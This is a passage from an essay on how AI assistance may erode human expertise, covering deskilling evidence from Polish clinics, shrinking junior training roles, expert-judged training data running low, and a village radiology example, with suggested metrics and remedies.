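The Polish figures give some reason to doubt the usual recommendation, which is regular practice without the model. Doctors worked without the software in 47% of the examinations after its introduction, so if the software caused the fall, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work for a period with the software and a period without it. These trials could test whether the software causes a decline and whether regular practice without it helps.

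### Where the next experts come from

Trainees learn on routine cases, which are the first cases an organisation gives to a model. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue that AI may remove the junior jobs in which people acquire the judgment they need to supervise it. The mechanism is plausible, but they describe the economic data on such jobs as "somewhat cloudy", so this harm is still a conjecture.

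The loss of experts would also be slow. Suppose a specialty has 1,000 experts who each work for 30 years, so about 33 retire and 33 join every year. If the intake halves, there will still be about 830 experts after ten years, and few people will notice a shortage. After 30 years there will be 500, and rebuilding the specialty will take decades because there will be fewer experts to train new ones.

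The supply of training data could run out sooner. If experts start from the model's draft in nine cases out of ten, only about 1,000 of every 10,000 new records contain judgments formed without its influence. A model trained on all 10,000 mostly learns to reproduce the earlier model's outputs, which the experts appear to have approved. As with the support software, this matters most when something new appears, such as an unfamiliar disease.

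Operators can watch for both problems with figures they probably already have. One is the number of cases each trainee handles from start to finish before seeing the model's answer. The other is the share of new training records in which an expert answered first. If either falls towards zero, the organisation is using up expertise without replacing it.

The remedies are mostly untested. A hospital can reserve a random share of routine cases for trainees and have a senior doctor review them afterwards, which also produces fresh judgments for the next model. Rousse and Scapini propose apprenticeships in which novices use AI under a human mentor, in ways that build judgment instead of replacing it, and they call the idea exploratory. They think people who start with AI still learn something. One of them watched his eight-year-old daughter make and release a song in an afternoon with ChatGPT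 and a music generator. They say she learned to guide the tools and to tell when the lyrics failed to express what she meant, though she didn't learn to compose. It is unknown whether that kind of skill is enough to catch a model's mistake in medicine.

Much of this worry has less force in a village that has never had a radiologist, because it has no radiologist's skills to lose. A nurse there who reads scans with a model's help is doing something she couldn't do before. She could still lose other skills, such as taking a careful history, so an operator should monitor those. A government with a cheap model might also put off training its own specialists, though that too is conjecture.

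The reply is weaker for places that train experts. The village's model depends on radiologists at a teaching hospital, who supply its training data, audit its answers and notice when a new scanner causes errors. If the hospital stops training radiologists because the model handles the hospital's routine scans, the village will eventually rely on a model that nobody can correct.
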